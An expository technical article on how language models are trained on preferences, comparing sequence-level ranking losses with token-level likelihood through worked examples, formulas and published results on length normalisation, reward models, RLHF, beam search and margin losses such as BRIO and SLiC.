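# Sequence-level ranking losses and token-level likelihood in training language models on preferences

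## How a language model scores and learns from whole completions

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it can write an answer piece by piece or calculate the probability of an answer that someone else wrote. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, then steer it toward the answers people want. They can do this by imitation, collecting good answers and training the model to reproduce them. They can also use comparisons, in which people or a second model judge several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers judged better more probable relative to the worse ones.

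A loss function gives the number that training reduces, and one based on such comparisons is called a ranking loss. Search engineers have used ranking losses to order documents since the early 2000s. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) explicitly compares the prompt to a search query and the answers to the documents.

### From tokens to the probability of a completion

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols and makes it a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede, which has three symbols instead of the original eight.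 On real text, the procedure yields a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The most common words become single tokens and rarer ones are split into several, so the length of a text in tokens depends on the tokenizer as well as the text.

A completion is the whole text that a model produces, or trains on, in answer to a prompt. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and all the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the completion. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so practitioners take logarithms and add:

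$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_{|y|} \mid x, y_{<|y|})$$

Here π is the model, θ its parameters, x the prompt, y the completion, |y| its number of tokens, and y with subscript <t the tokens before position t. The left-hand side is the sequence log-probability. For example, a completion of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 has probability 0.05, and its sequence log-probability is −0.69 − 2.30, or about −3.0.

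The standard training objective, token-level likelihood, raises the probability of each next token in a given text. Pretraining applies it to documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies it to completions that developers have chosen, and usually leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss so the model learns to write responses rather than predict users' questions. During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the given text, but when it generates text, it predicts from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

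The token-level losses over one completion sum to exactly the negative of its sequence log-probability, so SFT already works on whole completions. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, accordingly treat next-token loss and sequence likelihood as one objective. SFT and preference training are nonetheless commonly distinguished by whether they work on tokens or whole responses. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls SFT a per-token update and contrasts it with methods that tune whole responses. This is a fair description of the training signal, but it can mislead about the mathematics. SFT lacks a second completion to compare with the first, and Lambert also notes that preference training supplies examples of what to avoid.

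The second completion seems to matter in practice. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports experiments with very small models on multiple-choice tasks. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone made the models somewhat better at ranking candidate answers, but they still did far worse than a classifier trained on both correct and incorrect answers. The classifier also had its own output layer, so the objective was not the only difference.

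### Three completions and two ways to score them

Suppose one prompt has three completions, and a human ranks them A, B, C from best to worst. The model gives them these values:

| Completion | Human rank | Sequence log-probability | Tokens | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −6.0 | 4 | −1.5 |
| B | 2 | −4.0 | 2 | −2.0 |
| C | 3 | −5.0 | 5 | −1.0 |

Ranking the completions by sum gives B, C, A, with the best completion last, and ranking them by average gives C, A, B, with the worst completion first. Each ranking gets one of the three pairs right, B above C for the sum and A above B for the average.

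The average is the simplest length-normalised score. A more general score divides the sequence log-probability by the number of tokens raised to a power α, where α = 0 gives the sum and α = 1 the average. In the example, C is both more probable and longer than A, so it scores higher for every α ≥ 0, and A can rank first only if the model's probabilities change.

People normalise scores by length because log-probabilities are never positive. Each further token can only lower the sum, so long completions tend to score worse than short ones whatever their quality. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that a model answering multiple-choice questions by raw log-probability may frequently pick the shortest option.

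Averaging log-probability over tokens can overcorrect and favour longer sequences. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) covers tests of subject–verb agreement in which the singular verb takes two tokens and the plural takes one. After the early stages of training, the two-token form always had the higher average. *LBR* (2026) reports a similar bias in recommender systems that score items by the log-probability of their titles. Normalisation favoured long titles and could lower accuracy. The paper attributes this to the average treating all tokens as equally informative. Once the first part of a catalogue title is fixed, only a few continuations are possible, so the later tokens have probabilities close to 1 and raise the average.

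Some evaluators divide a completion's log-probability by its number of characters or bytes instead of tokens, so that the divisor doesn't depend on the tokenizer. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, dividing by characters often ranked candidates better than dividing by tokens on two benchmarks, though not for every training method. The tokenizer matters most in comparisons between models. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers a model that has learned nothing and gives each of its V tokens the same probability. Its average loss per token is log V, so among such models the one with the smallest vocabulary looks best. This problem mostly doesn't arise in preference training, because all completions of a prompt use the same tokenizer.

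Summing token log-probabilities favours short completions when the sum is used to pick among finished ones, but it can make the model write longer ones when the sum is used in a ranking loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that when the preferred completion is the longer of the two, its extra tokens lower its sum, and training has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to compensate. When they removed length normalisation from their own loss, their models drifted toward longer and poorer text. Normalised losses are still in use, and the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of language models with them. But many well-known preference losses use sums, and neither choice has become standard.

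### What a ranking loss penalises

To build a ranking loss one needs several completions of a prompt, a score for each, an order among them, and a penalty for scores that break the order. Liu and colleagues write it for a list of any length as a function of two sets of numbers, the model's scores and the labels that say how good each completion is. Most methods use the smallest list, a preference pair: two completions of one prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The loss then takes the form

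$$\ell\big(s(x, y^{+}) - s(x, y^{-})\big)$$

where s is the score, y⁺ the preferred completion and y⁻ the rejected one. A common choice for the penalty is the logistic function, log(1 + e^(−Δ)), with Δ standing for the score difference. It is large when the rejected completion scores higher and shrinks toward zero as the preferred one pulls ahead. Applied to the three completions, it gives:

| Pair (better, worse) | Δ from sums | Penalty | Δ from averages | Penalty |
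|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −2.0 | 2.13 | +0.5 | 0.47 |
| A, C | −1.0 | 1.31 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| B, C | +1.0 | 0.31 | −1.0 | 1.31 |

The choice of score determines which pairs get the heaviest penalty in training. Both halves of the table use the same model and the same human ranking. With sums, the heaviest penalty falls on the pair A, B, which the averages already put in the right order, while with averages it falls on B, C, which the sums order correctly.

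*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) checked 33 published methods algebraically and found that 25 of them reduce to the same form, with a score for each completion, a weight for each prompt and a penalty on the score difference. Ten of the 25 are the same objective under different names. In that analysis, equivalent objectives give the same orderings and the same optimal decisions, but their training runs may still differ.

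The loss depends only on differences between the completions' log-probabilities, so it does not change when all of them shift by the same amount. If the three sequence log-probabilities fell from −6, −4 and −5 to −60, −58 and −59, every penalty computed from sums would stay the same, although the model would now almost never write any of the three completions. Token-level likelihood, by contrast, would drop sharply. Many methods therefore add an anchor term, an extra loss that keeps the model close to fluent text.

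Conversely, likelihood depends on things that do not affect a ranking. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the negative log-likelihood of a correct multiple-choice answer into parts for giving one of the listed options at all, choosing the right one among them, and spelling it out. For a model with uniform probabilities, the correct answers in the exam benchmark MMLU have a negative log-likelihood of about 135 bits on average, with about 95 bits from producing any listed option and 40 from choosing the right one. Accuracy depends only on that choice. The proportions differ for trained models, but the split is exact for any model.

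### Reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

The logistic penalty has a reading in terms of probability, which comes from a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability equal to i's strength divided by the sum of the two. Write each strength as the exponential of a reward r, divide top and bottom by i's strength, and only the difference between the two rewards is left:

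$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The negative logarithm of this probability is the logistic penalty again, so minimising that penalty over a set of preference pairs is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting of the judges' choices.

A reward model is a separate model that developers fit in this way. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, they take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, the reward. The reward has no absolute meaning, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction.

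The score in a Bradley–Terry model can also come from the language model being trained. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, show that if judges choose by this rule, the best-fitting reward equals the logarithm of a probability distribution over completions, up to a constant. The sequence log-probability could then serve as the reward. In the example above, the model would predict that a judge picks A over B with probability σ(−2), about 12%, and training on the human's choice would raise that probability. The argument holds only for the plain sum of token log-probabilities, because length-normalised scores do not generally correspond to a probability distribution. It also depends on the assumption about how judges choose. Dumoulin and colleagues find that a wrong assumption, such as treating a group of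 people with different views as one judge, can produce a badly tuned model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts. In the outline that Lambert gives, developers first fine-tune a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. In the last step the language model writes completions of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring completions more probable. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that chases its score too far can end up writing nonsense, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage:

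$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets its weight. In practice, it is estimated by sampling a completion from the model in training and subtracting the completion's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the model in training. If training has raised A's log-probability from −6.0 to −4.5, A contributes 1.5 each time the model generates it.

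RLHF uses comparisons between completions to train the reward model, and the reinforcement learning step then weights each sampled completion by its own estimated advantage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and applies the logistic loss to the language model's log-probabilities relative to the reference model's.

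## What next-token likelihood does not teach about the order of outputs

SFT cannot be relied on to raise the probability of every completion in line with its quality, because each training example contains one completion and the loss depends only on that completion. If SFT did this reliably, developers would not need a ranking loss.

### One reference per prompt

Most training sets pair each prompt with a single good completion, called the reference. At each position, the loss compares the model's probabilities with a target that puts probability 1 on the reference's next token and 0 on every other token. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives every reference token probability 1, so that the whole reference has probability 1 and every other completion has probability 0. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, call this a one-point target distribution. A model that matched it would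 rank the reference first and all other completions equally, whether they were careful paraphrases or gibberish.

Real models stop well short of zero loss, but the loss still depends only on the reference. Take the completions A, B and C from the previous section, with sequence log-probabilities of −6, −4 and −5, and let A be the reference. The loss is 6.0, and swapping the values of B and C would not change it. Training raises A's probability, and once that passes one half, A must outrank both B and C, which puts two of the three pairs in the right order. The order of B and C may still change during training, because the same parameters produce all three probabilities and text that resembles A tends to become more likely too. Zhao and colleagues accordingly describe likelihood-trained models as relying solely on generalisation to compare plausible completions.

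Label smoothing, a common adjustment, moves a small share β of the target probability from the reference token to the rest of the vocabulary, which makes the model less overconfident. But each of the other N − 1 tokens gets the same β/(N − 1), whether it is a synonym or nonsense, so the target still doesn't rank them.

In *BRIO*, Liu and colleagues tested whether BART, a pretrained model then widely used for summarisation, gives better summaries higher probability. BART generated candidate summaries of news articles, and the researchers kept the best and worst by ROUGE, a score for overlap with the reference summary. BART gave the better candidate the higher probability in 54.8% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The candidates were far apart in quality by this measure, with single-word ROUGE averaging 54.0 for the best and 33.5 for the worst. But both came from BART's own search for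 probable summaries, so a result near chance on these pairs does not mean that BART would fail to give a good summary higher probability than a random string.

The weak link between probability and quality persisted in larger models. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) trained translation models so that the log-probabilities of sampled translations correlated with scores from a separate quality model. A 13-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 86.4 on the XCOMET quality metric for English-to-Russian translation, while the same base model scored only 82.8 after SFT on top-scoring translations.

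### When search finds more probable outputs

A more thorough search for probable outputs can lower quality, which suggests that more probable outputs are not always better. Beam search builds a completion from left to right, keeping the k most probable partial versions, where k is the beam width. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested eight language pairs and found that in almost all cases translations got worse beyond some width. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

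Beam search can miss the most probable translation, so *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that always finds it. Further tokens can only lower a translation's score, so the search can discard any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far. The paper applies this search to an English-to-German model on 2,169 sentences.

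| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Missed the most probable translation | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (most probable token each time) | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

A translation model gave its highest probability to the empty translation, in which it ends the text at once, for 51.8% of sentences. Beam search gave usable translations only because it failed to find the empty one. A larger model had the same problem with 25.8% of sentences.

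An empty output can be more likely than any single good translation. If a translation has 25 tokens and each has probability 0.8, the whole translation has probability 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. An end marker with a probability of 0.5% at the first position makes the empty output more likely than that, although a model that samples at random would almost never stop there. This can happen because the probability of a good translation is divided among many wordings, while the empty output has only one form.

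Length normalisation became a standard fix because it removes most of this advantage. On roughly half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne found that it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, still slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Exact search scored 37.9 when they restricted outputs to the reference's length, which a system translating new text would not know. The model's most probable translation of a given length was therefore fairly good, and its worst errors came from comparing translations of different lengths. Yoshida and Goyal (2023) likewise found in *MAP's not dead yet* that the most probable outputs of a fixed length were more fluent and on topic than the most probable outputs overall. However, degenerate outputs of various kinds still ranked as most probable in variants of LLaMA-7B, Meta's 2023 language model.

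Searching for probable text also produces repetition. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) had a model trained on Wikipedia continue passages of 50 words. In its greedy continuations, 44% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text, and beam search with a width of 10 raised the share to 52%. Developers commonly responded with repetition blocking, which forbids any word that would complete a three- or four-word sequence already in the text. This stops the loops, but it also blocks repetition that people use naturally, and it doesn't change the model's probabilities. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2022 that software libraries often applied such fixes by default.

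These failures are less visible now because sampling has become more common than beam search for open-ended text, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Translation systems in production still mostly use beams of 4 to 10, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). Wider beams sometimes help, as in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), where about half of the languages benefited from a width of 7.

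The same problem appears when developers search over steps of reasoning. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters write several candidate steps at a time, then scored the candidates and kept the best. When the score was the model's own average log-probability, a search width of 4 lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points and Mistral's by 3.9, and left Qwen's about level. When a separate model trained to judge steps gave the scores, the same width raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Average log-probability does not have the bias toward short outputs that summed log-probability has, so that bias cannot explain the losses.

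Dalal and colleagues attribute them to noise in the score. If n − 1 wrong candidates have scores with random error of size σ, the best of those scores exceeds its true value by about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

When the correct candidate is better than the others by less than this, a wider search tends to pick a wrong candidate that scored high by chance. The experiment does not completely isolate noise, because the log-probability covered all the reasoning so far, while the trained judge scored only the latest step.

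### Prefixes the model wrote itself

A search compares the model's own completions, so exposure bias may also distort their order. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) introduced the term in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes how the bias arises in current SFT because the input resets to the correct text after each wrong prediction, so training never covers what follows a mistake. According to Zhao and colleagues, this also makes a model's probabilities noisier for its own outputs.

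One early fix fed some of the model's own words back as input but kept the reference as the target. Ranzato and colleagues show how this can fail. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target word is still "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice.

Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared a model's continuations of human-written prefixes with its continuations of prefixes it had generated itself. If errors accumulated, the human prefixes should have led to better continuations, and the advantage should have grown with prefix length. For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratio between the two BLEU scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. Shuffling the words of the human prefixes had a larger effect,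 but continuations of intact prefixes still scored only 6% to 10% higher.

Results for long reasoning are less reassuring. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on a larger model's reasoning, then compared its next-token predictions after its own text with those after the larger model's text. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions grew with length. Any two texts that drift apart would produce some of that growth, so it doesn't directly measure errors. Still, a mistake plausibly does more harm in a proof or calculation, where later steps depend on earlier ones, than in open-ended prose.

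Letting the smaller model write and the larger one supervise removes the original mismatch. But Wang and colleagues found that the larger model then gave poorer guidance because it had to continue from flawed text. Their own method returns to the last sound step and has the larger model continue from there, which improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

A theoretical result may help explain why the experiments differ. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how closely a trained model matches the distribution that produced its training text. If some setting of the model's parameters can match that distribution exactly, likelihood training gets closer to it with more data, and the error does not grow with length. Otherwise, when the best available model has a squared distance of ε² from the target,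 training on completions of H tokens may return a model whose squared distance is of order ε²H. With ε² = 0.0001 and H = 2,000, that is about 0.2, up to a constant. The paper also proves that no loss summed over tokens can avoid such growth in every case. A small model that imitates a much larger one could plausibly have this problem.

### The case for likelihood

Likelihood is the right objective for learning how often people write each completion. Zhao and colleagues describe the ideal setting as one with many references per prompt. If 70 of 100 translators choose one wording and 30 choose another, the loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The data then order the outputs by frequency, so a common mistake would still rank above a rare good answer. With one reference per prompt, the model has to infer these frequencies from other examples.

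Likelihood training also has practical advantages. A 500-token completion supplies 500 training targets, whereas a judgement between two completions supplies a single bit. Nobody has to generate or label bad completions. Optimisation is comparatively stable, and other methods often depend on a likelihood-trained model as a starting point. Ranzato and colleagues started from one because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a 10,000-word vocabulary, there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word sequences, and reinforcement learning from a random start would almost never find a good one.

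Attempts to replace likelihood entirely have had poor results. He et al. cite several comparisons in which adversarial training, partly meant to fix exposure bias, produced text that was no more convincing than the likelihood baseline's, and sometimes less so. A model trained with only *BRIO*'s ranking loss could score summaries but could no longer generate them.

### Repairs that keep the token-level loss

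Welleck and colleagues kept likelihood and added a penalty on tokens that the model should avoid. At each position they choose a set C of unwanted tokens and minimise

$$-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term, called unlikelihood, is small while an unwanted token is improbable: about 0.01 at a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 90%. In the token-level version, C contains the words that have already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. The sequence-level version has the model write a continuation and penalises each word that belongs to a repeated sequence, which also exposes the model to its own output during training.

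With both versions, the share of four-word sequences that were repeats fell from 44% to 6% under greedy decoding and from 52% to 1% under beam search. The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 updates. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the baseline's in 82% of comparisons, but perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, did not reflect the improvement and rose slightly from 25.6 to 26.7. A small amount of negative information had corrected an error that likelihood training left in place. That information came from a handwritten rule about repetition, however, and could not be used to distinguish true answers from false ones. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Ram and colleagues, 2025) instead used a preference objective over whole sequences, without human labels, and reported higher win rates than with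 next-token prediction.

It is also possible to change the penalty on the reference tokens themselves. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study losses of the form

$$f_q(p) = \frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

where p is the model's probability for the reference token. As q approaches 0 this becomes the usual −log p, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. The choice of q determines which tokens have the most influence, because the gradient on the correct token's raw score has size pᵠ(1 − p). For a token with probability 0.01, that is 0.99 under −log p and 0.0099 under 1 − p, a hundredfold difference. At probability 0.9 the two are nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.09.

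Which loss works better depends on how well the model already predicts the training text. Li and colleagues measure this as the average probability the model assigns to the reference tokens before fine-tuning.

| Task and model | Average probability beforehand | Score with −log p | Score with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
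| Puzzles with words drawn in text characters, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, the reference tokens to which the strong model assigns low probability seem to act mostly as noise. Training with −log p but skipping tokens with a probability below 0.2 raised the score to 38.2, slightly above the result for 1 − p. On the puzzles, nearly every correct token starts with a low probability, so 1 − p provides almost no gradient and the model learns nothing useful. In general instruction tuning, the better loss also depended on model size, with −log p ahead at 3 billion parameters and 1 − p ahead at 14 billion.

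These differences are large for such a small change to the loss, and they suggest that some of the weakness people attribute to SFT comes from its logarithm. But every loss in the family is lowest when the reference has probability 1, and none includes a second completion, so the order among the other completions still depends on how the model generalises.

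## Margin losses over sampled candidates

Even when a prompt has only one reference, training can use comparisons, because the model can generate more completions. Researchers in translation and summarisation developed a procedure for this between 2015 and 2022. They start with a model already trained with token-level likelihood, sample several completions (candidates) for each prompt, and score each one with an automatic quality metric. The loss then penalises the model when it does not favour a better candidate over a worse one by a set margin. Most versions add an anchor term to keep the model's text fluent.

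The losses are older than neural language models. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) uses losses from structured prediction, the branch of machine learning that deals with outputs such as whole sentences. Researchers in that field had long used them to train linear models.

### Candidates and quality scores

There are too many possible completions to list, so each method works with a small set. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) drew 100 random samples per sentence and found no significant benefit from more. Edunov and colleagues generally kept 16 candidates from beam search. In *BRIO*, Liu and colleagues also used 16, but took them from diverse beam search, which divides the beam into groups and discourages them from producing similar text.

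The quality measure usually compares a candidate with the reference. BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries, count the words and word sequences that the two share. In sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), Zhao and colleagues instead compared the model's internal states for the two texts. They matched spans of one, two, four and eight tokens in the candidate with the most similar spans in the reference, did the same in the other direction, and combined the results. This required no second model and kept ROUGE out of training, so they could use it for evaluation. Models trained this way scored about the same as models trained on candidates ranked by ROUGE.

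All of these measures score a candidate by its similarity to the reference. The ranking therefore applies information from the reference to other completions and adds no new human judgement.

### Expected risk

Expected risk does not use pairs. It averages the candidates' costs, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}} = \sum_{y \in S} c(y)\,Q(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\kappa}}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\kappa}}$$

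Here S is the set of candidates, c(y) is the cost of candidate y (for example, 1 minus its BLEU score), and Q(y) is its share of the probability within the set. The exponent κ controls how strongly Q concentrates on the most probable candidates.

Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates whose costs are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5, so the first is the best and the second the worst. They compare four models:

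| Probabilities of candidates 1, 2, 3 | Model's order | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 2, 3, 1 (reversed) | −0.50 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 3, 1, 2 | −0.61 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 3, 2 (correct) | −0.71 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 1, 3, 2 (correct) | −0.83 |

The last two models both order the candidates correctly, but the loss is lower for the one that puts more probability on the best candidate. The loss reaches its minimum of −1.0 only when all the probability is on that candidate, so training on expected risk keeps changing a model after the order is correct.

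Differentiating the loss shows how it treats each candidate:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \kappa\,Q(y)\,\big(c(y) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}\big)$$

Training raises the log-probabilities of candidates whose costs are below the current average and lowers the rest, in proportion to each candidate's share of the probability. Suppose the completions A, B and C from the first section, with sequence log-probabilities of −6, −4 and −5, have costs of 0, 0.5 and 1. With κ = 1, their shares are 9%, 67% and 24%, and the expected cost is 0.58. B's cost is only slightly below that, but training raises B about as strongly as A because B has seven times A's share. Training therefore raises a good candidate only weakly when the model gives it a low probability.

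Reinforcement learning optimises a quantity similar to expected risk. Edunov and colleagues note that REINFORCE, which Ranzato and colleagues had used for sequence-level training, typically relies on one sampled completion and a separately estimated baseline reward. Expected risk uses several completions and takes their average cost as the baseline.

### Hinge losses and the size of the margin

A hinge loss compares two candidates and stops once the better one has a sufficient lead:

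$$\max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(x, y^{+}) - s(x, y^{-})\,]\big)$$

where m is the margin and s the model's score. For A, B and C, a margin of 1 on summed log-probabilities and no margin on per-token averages give these losses:

| Pair (better, worse) | Lead by sum | Loss, margin 1 | Lead by average | Loss, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −2.0 | 3 | +0.5 | 0 |
| A, C | −1.0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, C | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 1 |

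With sums, B leads C by exactly the margin, so the pair has no further effect on training. The logistic penalty from the first section would still be 0.31 for that pair and would keep increasing B's lead. When a pair's lead is smaller than the margin, the hinge's gradient with respect to the two scores has the same size regardless of the shortfall. Without a margin, the hinge stops separating the scores as soon as their order is right, even if the lead is tiny.

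The margin can be the same for every pair, or it can depend on how much the candidates differ. Edunov and colleagues scale it by the difference in cost. Liu and colleagues scale it by distance in the ranking. If y₁ is the best candidate, y₂ the next best and so on, the *BRIO* loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; s(x, y_j) - s(x, y_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

With summed scores and λ = 1, A now has to lead C by 2, so that pair's loss rises from 2 to 3 and the total from 5 to 6. Rank distance doesn't measure how far apart the candidates are in quality, so the required margins would stay the same even if A and B were nearly identical and C were nonsense.

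The losses also differ in how many pairs they use. With 16 candidates, Edunov and colleagues' max-margin loss compares the best one with whichever the model scores highest, and their multi-margin loss compares it with each of the other 15. The multi-margin loss is zero once the best candidate outscores each of the others by the required margin, regardless of how the model orders the rest. *BRIO* compares all 120 pairs, so it also trains the model to rank the weaker candidates.

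The effect of a margin depends on how the score is scaled. For news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and divided each sequence log-probability by the square of the length. For two summaries of 60 tokens, a score difference of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of 3.6 in sequence log-probability, which makes the better summary about 37 times as probable. The required gap grows with the difference in rank, reaching 54 between the first and last of 16 candidates. In their final models, Zhao and colleagues used a constant margin of 10 on summed log-probabilities, which requires the better candidate in every pair to be about 22,000 times as probable as the worse one.

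### The anchor term

To stop all the candidates from becoming improbable together, developers usually keep training on the reference at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

The first term is ordinary token-level likelihood, and γ is the weight of the ranking term. Zhao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which keeps the model's next-token predictions close to those it made before ranking began. The likelihood term instead raises the probability of the reference. Both are computed at the positions of the reference's tokens, whereas RLHF applies its KL penalty to completions that the model samples.

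Edunov and colleagues tested two other ways to combine the losses. One uses the sequence-level loss when the model's token-level loss on an example is at least as good as a fixed baseline's, and the token-level loss otherwise. The other picks one of the two losses at random for each example. A weighted sum did slightly better than the first and clearly better than the second.

Like the margin, γ depends on the units. *BRIO* worked best on the CNN/DailyMail summaries with γ = 100, but in the formula as written, the ranking term is still weaker than the likelihood term, because dividing by squared length shrinks its effect on a 60-token summary by a factor of 3,600. Each pair that falls short of the margin contributes a gradient of magnitude 100/3,600, or about 0.03, with respect to a summary's sequence log-probability, and the best candidate's 15 pairs together contribute about 0.4. The likelihood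 term contributes a gradient of magnitude 1 for the reference. On XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, *BRIO* used the same γ with a length exponent of only 0.6. A single pair then contributes about 13 for a 30-token summary, so the ranking term dominates.

### First comparisons in translation

Edunov and colleagues compared seven losses on German-to-English translation of talks. Each of the five sequence losses included a token-level likelihood term with label smoothing. Two of these five do not appear above: sequence likelihood, which raises the best candidate's share of the probability within the set, and softmax-margin, which does the same but penalises worse candidates more.

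| Loss | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Token-level likelihood | 31.78 |
| Token-level likelihood with label smoothing | 32.23 |
| Max-margin | 32.55 |
| Multi-margin | 32.59 |
| Sequence likelihood | 32.68 |
| Softmax-margin | 32.71 |
| Expected risk | 32.84 |

Expected risk scored 0.61 points higher than label smoothing, which had scored 0.45 higher than plain likelihood. Scores varied by only 0.07 to 0.10 between runs with different random starting values, so the advantage of sequence training is real but modest. The sequence losses were all within 0.29 points of one another.

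The improvement was larger for weaker models. An older recurrent network gained 2.75 points on the same task, from 23.93 to 26.68. On the much larger English-to-French task, a strong model gained 0.37 points, and a version with a better architecture gained 0.20. Expected-risk training also added more to a model trained with label smoothing (0.64 points) than to one trained without it (0.33). Edunov and colleagues attribute the difference to the smoothed model's less sharply peaked probabilities.

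On a headline-writing task, each of three ROUGE variants improved when it was the training cost. But training on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, lowered ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, from 18.10 to 17.61. Part of the gain therefore came from fitting the chosen measure.

All of these results used online candidates, which the current model generates anew each time a sentence comes up. A smaller experiment compared them with offline candidates, which the starting model generates once before training. Online candidates gave 32.85 BLEU, offline candidates gave 32.44, and label smoothing alone gave 32.21, so most of the online gain was lost with offline candidates. Edunov and colleagues explain that the model may learn to separate old candidates after one update, and the candidates then no longer reflect its current mistakes. But offline training processed data 26 times as fast.

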